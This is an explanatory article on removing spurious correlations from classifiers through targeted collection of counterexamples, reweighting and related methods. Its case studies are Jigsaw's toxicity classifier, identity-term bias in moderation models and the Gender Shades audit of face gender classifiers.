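# Collecting anti-stereotypical examples to remove spurious correlations from classifiers

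## What a spurious correlation is and how training data can break it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but does not determine the label and may not hold in use. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes networks that recognised pneumonia in chest X-rays using the metal tokens in scans from different hospitals rather than signs of the disease.

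The most direct way to break a spurious correlation is to add the missing cases to the training data. An anti-stereotypical example is a training example whose label contradicts the spurious correlation. It is also called a minority-group example, a bias-conflicting example, or a counterexample. Targeted collection means gathering new examples because they contradict the correlation or belong to an under-represented group.

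### Why average accuracy hides the problem

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "doctor" or "nurse". Developers start from examples that people have already labelled and adjust the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the numbers that make the average error smallest:

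minimise (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and its label, n is the number of examples, and the loss ℓ grows as the classifier's output gets further from the label. The formula doesn't account for why a feature goes with a label, so using any feature that predicts the label lowers the average loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with a doctor's job.

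In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues imagine training data in which 95% of the doctors present as men and 95% of the nurses as women. With those proportions, 1,000 photographs split evenly between doctors and nurses would show 475 male doctors, 25 female doctors, 25 male nurses and 475 female nurses. Of the 500 men, 475 are doctors, so "man" predicts "doctor" 95% of the time. A classifier that ignores coats and stethoscopes and labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse gets 950 of the 1,000 right. It will do about as well on new photographs from the same source, because they have the same mix. A developer who checks only average accuracy would think the classifier is good, even though it mislabels every female doctor and every male nurse.

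To see the failure, the developer has to split the data into groups. A group is a subset defined by an attribute or by a label together with an attribute, so job and sex give four groups here. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, and here it is zero. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports the gap between average and worst-group accuracy for real networks. On Waterbirds, the standard benchmark, standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

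The doctor and nurse example also has a real counterpart in *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a technique that highlights the parts of an image behind a network's answer. The researchers trained a network on the top 250 search-engine images for each job, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on further images from the search engine but got only 82% right at test time, and the highlights fell on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping the size of each class the same. The retrained network got 90% right on a more balanced test set, and the highlights moved to white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The 90% is an average, so accuracy could still be lower for some groups.

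Ten years later, the same shortcut appeared in a general-purpose model. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on photographs of people at work. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of male doctors. It correctly labelled only 13.4% of the female doctors and 37.2% of the male doctors. The model was poor at recognising doctors of either sex, but it mistook female doctors for nurses about twice as often as it did male doctors.

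### Why a few missing cases may not be enough

Suppose the hospital finds another 50 female doctors and 50 male nurses. That triples the number of rare cases. The set now has 550 men, of whom 475 are doctors, so "man" still predicts "doctor" about 86% of the time.

Whether 86% is low enough depends on what else the classifier can use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature: predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The paper's experiments used artificial data in which a core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut did so less often. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but its signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier for those data would. Linear models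 hardly showed the effect, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it, and more depth made it worse. It also appeared in images where the shortcut was the colour of a large circle and the core feature was the colour of a smaller square. Faces and hair often take up more of a staff photograph than a stethoscope does, so a classifier could easily still rely on a shortcut that is right 86% of the time.

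LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a more pessimistic result for a network with one hidden layer. The true label depends on a combination of two inputs, and the shortcut is a third input. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and this then hinders its learning of the true pattern. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the common cases and to 0 on the rare cases. The proof assumes that the share of rare cases shrinks towards zero. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true pattern, although it never unlearns the shortcut. If that holds more widely, a modest fixed share of counterexamples would help considerably even when the groups remain far from balanced.

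### Collecting, dropping or weighting

Removing the link completely requires an equal allocation, where allocation means the share of a training set that comes from each group. The hospital could collect 450 more female doctors and 450 more male nurses, which would bring every group to 475 and the set to 1,900 photographs. It could also use resampling, which means dropping common examples or repeating rare ones. Dropping common examples at random until each group has 25 would leave 100 of the 1,000 photographs. With reweighting, the hospital could keep all 1,000 and make each rare one count 19 times as much in the average error, since 475 / 25 = 19.

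In all three cases "man" no longer predicts "doctor", but the amount of information behind the balance differs greatly. Survey statisticians measure the difference with the effective sample size, a formula that Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, credit to Kish's work of 1965:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

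The 950 common photographs have weight 1 and the 50 rare ones have weight 19. The weights add up to 950 + 950 = 1,900, and their squares add up to 950 + 50 × 361 = 19,000. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives 1,900² / 19,000 = 190. So a weighted average over the 1,000 photographs is about as precise as a plain average over 190 photographs spread evenly across the four groups, because the 50 rare photographs carry half of the total weight.

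| Fix | New photographs | Training set | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 450 of each rare kind | 900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Collect 50 of each, then weight rare cases about 6.3-fold | 100 | 1,100 | about 518 |
| Weight rare cases 19-fold | 0 | 1,000 | 190 |
| Drop common cases | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The second row combines the partial collection from before with weights that remove the remaining correlation. By this measure, adding 100 well-chosen photographs nearly triples what weighting alone achieves.

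The formula measures the precision of a weighted average and does not predict a classifier's accuracy. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that it depends only on the weights, so it does not reflect the quantity being estimated or how varied the examples are. For example, if the hospital uses 19 copies of each rare photograph instead of weighting it, every file has weight 1 and the formula returns 1,900, though the set still has only 25 female doctors.

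The formula never ranks dropping above weighting, but experiments with classifiers depart from it as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that the two performed about equally across four benchmarks. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with common cases dropped, 78.4% with rare cases drawn more often during training, and 73.5% with standard training. Training was also much faster with dropping.

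One reason is that weights can lose their effect on a neural network as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports a strong effect early in training, but after enough training, most ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave results indistinguishable from no weights. A smaller repeat, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), came to the same conclusion. Sagawa and colleagues describe a closely related effect in large networks, which can fit every training example almost perfectly. Once the loss is near zero in every group, an objective that stresses the worst group has little left to reduce. Stopping training early or penalising large parameter values restores part of the effect but adds settings to tune.

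### Shortcuts that arise by chance

Balancing men and women in the training data does not balance other features. Suppose half of all staff photographs have a window in the background, whatever the person's job. Each female doctor after the first has probability 1/2 of matching her in having or lacking a window, so the probability that all n female doctors match is 2^(1−n), as *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) shows. This is 1 in 16 for n = 5, 1 in 512 for n = 10, and about 1 in 17 million for n = 25.

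Twenty-five examples can mislead a classifier, because a photograph has many irrelevant features and some will match the labels by chance. Among 1,000 independent yes/no features, about two will perfectly predict the labels of ten examples, either directly or in reverse. With 25 examples a perfect match is very unlikely, but about four features will predict at least 20 of the labels. Giving the examples more weight doesn't help, because it also gives more weight to these chance matches. Each new photograph halves the probability that a given feature still matches perfectly.

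The common class offers some protection. About half of the female nurses will also have a window behind them, so the window doesn't help tell the classes apart. Hackstein and Bender note that this protection fails for features that seldom occur in the common class, such as a copyright tag, and that very large imbalances cause other training problems. Their results on three image datasets allow a rough comparison between adding common images and adding rare ones. They fill each training batch evenly from both classes and score classifiers by F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. On a dataset of smiling and unsmiling faces, 100 rare and 1,000 common images gave 77.6%. Increasing the common images to 3,000 raised the score to 81.3%, whereas 200 rare and 2,000 common images gave 85.0%. The smaller set with more rare images also scored about six points higher on each of the other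 two datasets.

### Other ways to supply the missing cases

Collected examples come from new people, rooms and cameras, so they can break spurious correlations that nobody has noticed. The alternatives to collecting data differ mainly in how much new information they add.

In counterfactual revision, a person edits an example just enough to change its correct label, for instance by turning "a dull film" into "a gripping film" in a review. The rest of the text stays the same, so it can no longer predict the label. Augmentation makes new training examples by automatically altering existing ones. Ye and colleagues list rotation, cropping and added noise as typical alterations, but none of these breaks the link between being male and being a doctor in the staff photographs, since a rotated photograph of a male doctor still shows a male doctor. To break such a link, augmentation has to alter the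 shortcut itself. In generation, a model produces entirely new examples, such as pictures of female doctors, so their variety and correctness depend on the model.

Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's internal features and refits only its final classification step on balanced data. This takes little compute, but it assumes that the network has already learned the true features alongside the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers a setting where that assumption fails.

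### What the remedies cost

A fair comparison has to include the work of finding the shortcut, labelling groups, and obtaining and checking examples, as well as the accuracy lost elsewhere and the burdens on the people recorded.

A shortcut has to be identified before anyone can collect counterexamples to it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, tests a suspected cue on training examples that contain the cue but have a label that contradicts it. If the classifier gives these examples the label associated with the cue more often than it gives that label to examples without the cue, it probably relies on the cue. For the staff photographs, that means counting how many male nurses the classifier labels as doctors, though the set has only 25 male nurses.

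Group labels record an attribute, such as sex, for each example, and they matter most for choosing between trained models. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose between models without attribute labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Methods that infer the groups recover part of the lost accuracy. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports 80.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with inferred groups, compared with 85.8% with true groups and 57.3% with standard training. Even true labels are little use if the rare groups are tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) traces erratic results to validation data with only two examples per rare group, so that a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

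Obtaining examples can be the largest expense. If 5% of the doctors in a source are women and nobody can search by sex, finding 450 of them means looking through about 9,000 doctors' photographs. Rewritten and generated examples avoid the search but need checking, because an edit can change the classifier's answer without changing the true label. Hackstein and Bender's method generates edited images and needs a teacher to label each one. It did better than balanced batches in nearly every comparison, but the teacher in the experiments was a second classifier, trained on better data than a developer with this problem would have. In practice, an expert would label the images.

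Balancing the data can lower accuracy elsewhere, and the loss is easy to miss. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated a medical prediction task with two groups of patients and weighted the data so that group and outcome looked independent. The same method gives the rare staff photographs 19 times the weight of the common ones. When the smaller group truly had the condition more often (13.5% against 10%), the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The link between group and outcome was real in that simulation, so the weights removed useful information. Someone therefore has to judge correctly whether a correlation is spurious before balancing the data.

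The burden on the people recorded grows as the group gets smaller. The hospital has 25 female doctors in its files and would need 450 more. Some of those women would have to agree to be photographed, and the dataset would record their sex as well as their faces. A record of someone's ethnicity, illness or sexual orientation can harm them if it leaks. Weighting examples leaves the number of people in the data unchanged and dropping examples reduces it, though both methods still need the group labels.

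## Toxic comments: adding harmless sentences that mention identity groups

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools for moderating online discussion, ran an early test of targeted collection. Its researchers had trained a classifier to score comments for toxicity, but it gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traces the problem to the training data and describes an attempt to fix it by adding harmless sentences that mention the affected groups.

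### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

The training data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk Pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled each comment as toxic, meaning so rude or unreasonable that it would probably make people leave the discussion, or as non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the toxic share among comments containing the word:

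P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

A comment containing "gay" was therefore about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. On these rounded figures, about 640 training comments contained the word, about 370 of them toxic and 270 harmless. The classifier was a neural network that could in principle have used the surrounding words to tell them apart, but Dixon and colleagues argue that the training data had too few harmless cases to force it to learn the difference.

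To look for similar imbalances, the team listed 51 identity terms by hand and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Queer" appeared in 0.30% of toxic comments and 0.06% of all comments, and "homosexual" appeared in 0.80% of toxic comments and 0.20% of all comments. "Black" (0.70% and 0.60%) and "feminist" (0.05% in both) appeared about equally often in both sets of comments.

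Dixon and colleagues distinguish this bias in the classifier from unfairness in its use. A site that deletes every comment above a certain toxicity score would silence people who write about being gay. If moderators instead read the high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, comments that mention "gay" would appear sooner and other comments would wait longer.

### Choosing the 4,620 sentences

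For each term with a marked imbalance, the team added harmless text until the toxic share among examples with that term matched the share in the whole dataset. For "gay", 370 of the 640 existing comments were toxic. Lowering that share to the dataset's 9.6% would take roughly 3,200 more harmless examples, for a total of about 3,850.

That estimate doesn't account for length, which the team also balanced. Toxic comments tended to be short, and the network was sensitive to length, so the team sorted comments into length bands and matched the toxic share within each band. If all the new sentences had been long, the classifier could have learned to stop associating "gay" with toxicity in long comments while still doing so in short ones.

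The sentences came from Wikipedia articles. Harmless comments mentioning these groups would have been closer to what the classifier had to judge, but their scarcity had caused the problem. Article text was plentiful, and the team avoided labelling it by assuming it was non-toxic. When they checked 1,000 of the new examples, 99.5% were non-toxic. At that rate, about 23 of the 4,620 additions were mislabelled. The additions enlarged the training set by only 3.6%.

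### Was it the choice of sentences or just more data?

Extra data can improve a classifier whatever they contain, and adding encyclopaedia text might change its behaviour in other ways. Dixon and colleagues therefore trained three versions of the same network. The baseline used only the original comments, the control added 4,620 randomly chosen pieces of Wikipedia article text, and the bias-mitigated version instead added the 4,620 targeted sentences. They trained each version ten times because results vary between training runs.

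They measured general performance on 31,866 Talk Page comments held out of training, and bias on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. They made the artificial sentences by writing templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___" and filling the blank with each identity term in turn. Every term appears in the same templates, so any difference in error rates between terms comes from the terms themselves.

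The general measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For bias, the team defined an equality difference:

false-positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-toxic template sentences that the classifier labels toxic. FPRₜ is the same rate among sentences containing term t, and the sum runs over all the terms. The false-negative equality difference has the same form but uses the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses. Both differences are zero if the error rates are the same for every term. The classifier outputs scores, so the team set the threshold for "toxic" where the false-positive and false-negative rates were equal on the general test set.

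| Measure | Baseline | Random additions | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on Talk Page comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False-positive difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False-negative difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

A single model cannot produce a total of 74.13, because each of the 51 differences is at most 1. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reprints the baseline and targeted totals divided by ten, as 7.413 and 5.294, so the original totals probably add up all ten training runs. If so, a term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of 14.5 percentage points in the baseline and 10.4 points after the targeted additions. Either way, the total fell by 29%.

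Adding random article text raised the false-positive difference about 5% above the baseline, so neither the extra volume nor the encyclopaedic style explains the improvement. The targeted sentences also reduced the false-negative difference by 16%, although they were all harmless and the team had aimed only at false positives. General AUC fell by just 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every sentence the same label gets a perfect score of zero on both equality differences. That did not happen here, since AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960. But about 70% of the false-positive difference remained, and the templates are much simpler than what people write.

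### The deployed service on real comments

Jigsaw later applied the same remedy to the model behind Perspective, its free service that returns a toxicity score for any text a website sends it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by 2021. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the model's first release with its sixth, which included the added data.

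One of their measures is the probability that a toxic sentence that doesn't mention a group gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence that does. On the template sentences, this probability rose from 43% to 91% for "homosexual", from 57% to 84% for "gay" and from 67% to 98% for "lesbian". In the first release, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" got the higher score more often than not.

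Another measure compares harmless sentences only with each other. A harmless sentence with "gay" got a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence about another group 98% of the time in the first release and 97% of the time in the sixth. The added data had narrowed the gap in scores enough to separate most harmless sentences from toxic ones, but the word "gay" still raised the score.

For a more realistic test, Borkan and colleagues used 1.8 million comments from online forums, now known as Civil Comments. Raters marked the groups mentioned in 450,000 of the comments, so the test covered phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms would miss. Here too, comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people were more often toxic (28%, compared with 8% overall). Later experiments on dividing a collection budget between groups also use Civil Comments.

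The sixth release did better than the first for most groups on comments shorter than 100 characters, but little changed on all comments together. This fits with Jigsaw having added mostly short comments, where the imbalance was largest. Performance did not improve for groups that received no additional harmless text, such as Black and Asian people.

These patterns suggest that the added text caused the gains, but the comparison lacks the random control of the original experiment, and Jigsaw may have changed other things between the two releases. In both releases, harmless comments about the groups that people attack most often online tended to score too high.

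### Weighting the comments already there

Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit without new text. They assume that, without social prejudice, the toxicity of a comment would not depend on which group it mentions, and they treat the real data as a skewed sample from that fairer world. To undo the skew, they multiply each comment's loss by a weight:

w = P(y) / P(y | z)

Here y is a comment's label, and z is its length and the identity terms it contains. P(y) is the share of all comments that have label y, and P(y | z) is the share among comments with the same terms and length. If we ignore length, a harmless comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.904 / 0.42, or about 2.1, and a toxic one gets 0.096 / 0.58, or about 0.17. The weighted toxic share among "gay" comments is then 9.6%, the same as in the whole dataset. In practice, the researchers estimate P(y | z) with a small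 classifier whose only inputs are the terms and the length.

With Jigsaw's Wikipedia data and network, weighting cut the false-positive difference by 35% and the false-negative difference by 32%, compared with 29% and 16% for the added sentences. Weighting's general AUC was slightly lower, at 0.956 against 0.959. Zhang and colleagues took the results for added sentences from the original study and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so it is fairest to say that the two methods performed about equally well.

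They reached a similar result on the 1.8 million forum comments, where they trained both versions themselves. The false-positive difference was 3.088 with standard training, 0.180 after they added 15,249 comments, and 0.085 with weighting. Weighting again slightly lowered general AUC (0.922 against 0.928), and this time the drop was statistically significant. Neither method significantly reduced the false-negative difference.

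Weighting could compete partly because the weights are mild. The 640 "gay" comments have an effective sample size of about 330 after weighting, a loss of about half, compared with about four-fifths for the staff photographs. Jigsaw's data already held about 270 harmless comments with the word "gay", whereas the hospital had 25 female doctors. Weighting has fewer examples to use for rarer terms such as "transgender", which appeared in only about 26 of the training comments.

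The weights also have to depend on the label. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) tested giving every comment with an identity term ten times the weight, whether toxic or harmless. The false-positive difference rose slightly, from 2.77 to 2.90. Weighting both kinds of comment equally leaves "gay" as good a predictor of toxicity as before.

### Penalising reliance on identity words

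Liu and Avci's own method leaves the data alone and changes what the network minimises during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (attribution of each identity term)²

A word's attribution is its contribution to the toxicity score. To calculate it, the researchers move from a neutral input to the comment in 50 small steps and add up how strongly each word affects the score at each step. The penalty grows when the score depends on an identity term, and the constant λ sets the penalty's strength.

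With the penalty, the toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while the score of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. The penalty removed nearly all of the measured bias on template sentences, where the false-positive difference fell from 2.77 to 0.01 and the false-negative difference from 3.51 to 0.11, averaged over five training runs. General AUC improved from 0.948 to 0.960. Liu and Avci used their own network, so their false-positive and false-negative differences are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

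It also increased training time from 1 minute to 30. Using 10 steps instead of 50 would cut this to 6 minutes. More seriously, the classifier learns to ignore identity terms even when the writer uses one as an insult. It would have trouble detecting a schoolyard taunt that consists of little more than the word "gay".

A simpler method hides the identity terms from the classifier. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call this "blindness" and report that it makes scores more consistent between groups without harming the classifier. Liu and Avci found more harm when they replaced every identity term with the same placeholder. Both equality differences fell to zero, as they must when all the terms look identical. But among real comments containing identity terms, the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose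 from 5.7% to 8.1%.

Garg and colleagues also tested counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises the classifier when swapping one identity term for another changes its score. It made scores more consistent too, and unlike blindness, it keeps the identity terms in the classifier's input.

### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | What the developer must have | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
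| Targeted sentences | A list of terms, the toxic share for each term and length, and a source of harmless text | Groups that receive no new text, and text unlike real comments |
| Weights that depend on the label | A list of terms, the existing labels, and grounds for believing that toxicity should not depend on the group | Terms with few harmless comments |
| Penalty on identity terms | A list of terms | Identity terms used as insults |
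| Hiding identity terms | A list of terms | Comments whose meaning depends on the group |

All four methods start from a hand-written list of terms. The list can miss indirect references to a group and catch words with other meanings, such as "black" and "white" used as colours. Dixon and colleagues hoped that later researchers would automate this step, and *UNMASK* partly does. After confirming that a classifier relies on a cue, it sorts the training examples by label and by whether they contain the cue, then drops examples until the groups are equal in size. The method needs no annotator, and the researchers tested it on Civil Comments. However, the cues it finds are patterns in the text, so it still depends on the wording of a comment.

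Developers can adjust a finished classifier without retraining it, for example by raising the threshold for "toxic" or by sending uncertain comments to a person. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues against relying on these adjustments, because both use scores that training has already skewed. For instance, if the classifier is confidently wrong about harmless comments that mention gay people, it will not send them to a person.

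### Moderation models still over-flag identity terms

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024: Perspective and the services of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In one experiment, they compared each of Jigsaw's template sentences with a copy that named the dominant group instead. Every service gave higher hate scores to the sentences about LGBTQIA+ people. The word "gay" alone raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

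They also read a sample of the harmless sentences that each service had wrongly flagged. The presence of an identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence accounted for 27% of Microsoft's errors, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Perspective's low figure may reflect Jigsaw's years of work on the problem, though the audit cannot confirm this. It could also be partly because Perspective flagged less in general. On a dataset of implicit hate speech, it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

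Many platforms are now moving to moderation tools built on language models. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three of these on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people:

| Moderation model | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
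|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

At least one older filter had already flagged every sentence in this comparison, so the percentages overstate how often the models flag ordinary text. They also don't show that the flagged sentences were harmless, since web pages that mention transgender people may contain more sexual material. Stranisci and colleagues have some evidence on this from a separate sample of 500 sentences, in which two annotators would have kept 91.3% of those that the models flagged. Both annotators were linguistics students, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

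Reclaimed slurs are a harder version of the same problem, because members of a group may use with pride a word that outsiders use to attack them. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts that community members had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

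Developers can give some of these systems new instructions, which takes far less work than collecting data. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, its average violation score fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The model had become more lenient overall, which raises the risk of missing real abuse. Jigsaw's remedy would probably not help much here either, because Wikipedia articles seldom use a slur the way friends within a group do, so the missing examples would have to come from the communities themselves.

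Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers customers no direct help moving to another service. Jigsaw has published its template sentences and labelled forum comments, so sites can run the same checks on a replacement.

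## Face analysis: new photographs of darker-skinned women after a public audit

The best-known effort to collect faces missing from training data followed a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers, which label a face as male or female. They mislabelled between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women. Within seven months of receiving the results, the companies that made the classifiers had cut those errors sharply, and at least two had gathered new photographs.

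The audit grew out of an art installation, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, was using commercial software to track people's heads for the installation, and it worked so unreliably for darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned teammate had to give the demonstrations. Buolamwini then submitted her own photographs to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and when a program did find one, it consistently got her gender wrong.

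### The Gender Shades audit

To measure the problem, Buolamwini and Gebru (*Gender Shades*, 2018) needed a test set with enough faces in every group. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% of Adience, a standard test for gender classifiers. So Buolamwini and Gebru collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold many seats. Their Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. The portraits are also easy cases because the sitters face the camera in steady light.

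The audit graded skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. The scale runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three annotators graded each portrait, and a surgical dermatologist set the final grade. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. One-step errors are likely when someone grades skin from a photograph, but most of them don't change which group a portrait falls in. The annotators judged gender from names, titles and appearance, so "woman" here means someone they perceived as a woman.

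In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The error rate is the share of a group's faces that a product labelled with the wrong gender:

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
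| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

For women with type VI skin, two of the products were wrong more than 46% of the time, which is close to guessing.

An ordinary benchmark would have hidden most of this. If IBM's error rate in each group stayed the same but the groups had the proportions of IJB-A, its overall error would be

0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%

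instead of 12.1%, because nearly 60% of the people in IJB-A are lighter-skinned men.

Differences in photo quality could have produced the same pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore checked the results for the South African portraits alone, which were about as sharp as the European ones and showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's product still mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, IBM's 33.1% and Face++ 36.0%.

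### Fifteen months later

The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before naming them publicly. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
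|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

The benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's errors on them fell from about 56 to 4, and IBM's from about 94 to 46.

Overall accuracy rose for all three companies, and the error rate for lighter-skinned men, already near zero, did not increase. Darker-skinned women make up a fifth of the benchmark, but their gains account for roughly half of IBM's overall improvement and more than 70% of the improvement at Microsoft and Face++. Overall accuracy would have risen much less on a test set with fewer darker-skinned women.

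IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark, but it counted only the answers in which the classifier was at least 99% confident. The auditors counted every answer and got 17.0%.

### Did the new photographs close the gap?

In June 2018, Microsoft announced that it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, started collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It did not say how many photographs it added or what each change contributed.

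IBM's new model also had both new training data (half a million images "with balanced types") and a different underlying neural network, its chief Watson architect, Ruchir Puri, told MIT Media Lab. He said IBM had been working on it for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the audit. For a separate training set announced in 2018, IBM used the location tags on Flickr photographs to balance countries, according to eWeek's *IBM Addresses AI Bias with Massive Image Archive*. Location is a rough stand-in for skin type, because a fifth of the South African members of parliament in the benchmark had lighter skin. Face++ seems to have published no comparable account in English.

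The audits show that companies could close most of the gap within months without losing accuracy elsewhere, but not how much of the improvement came from the new photographs and how much from the new networks. Separating the two effects would take a controlled experiment like the one on toxic comments, and no company has published one.

Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The audited companies never received the benchmark itself, but the first paper described it in enough detail for them to rebuild it, as IBM did. Some of their gain may therefore be specific to formal portraits of politicians.

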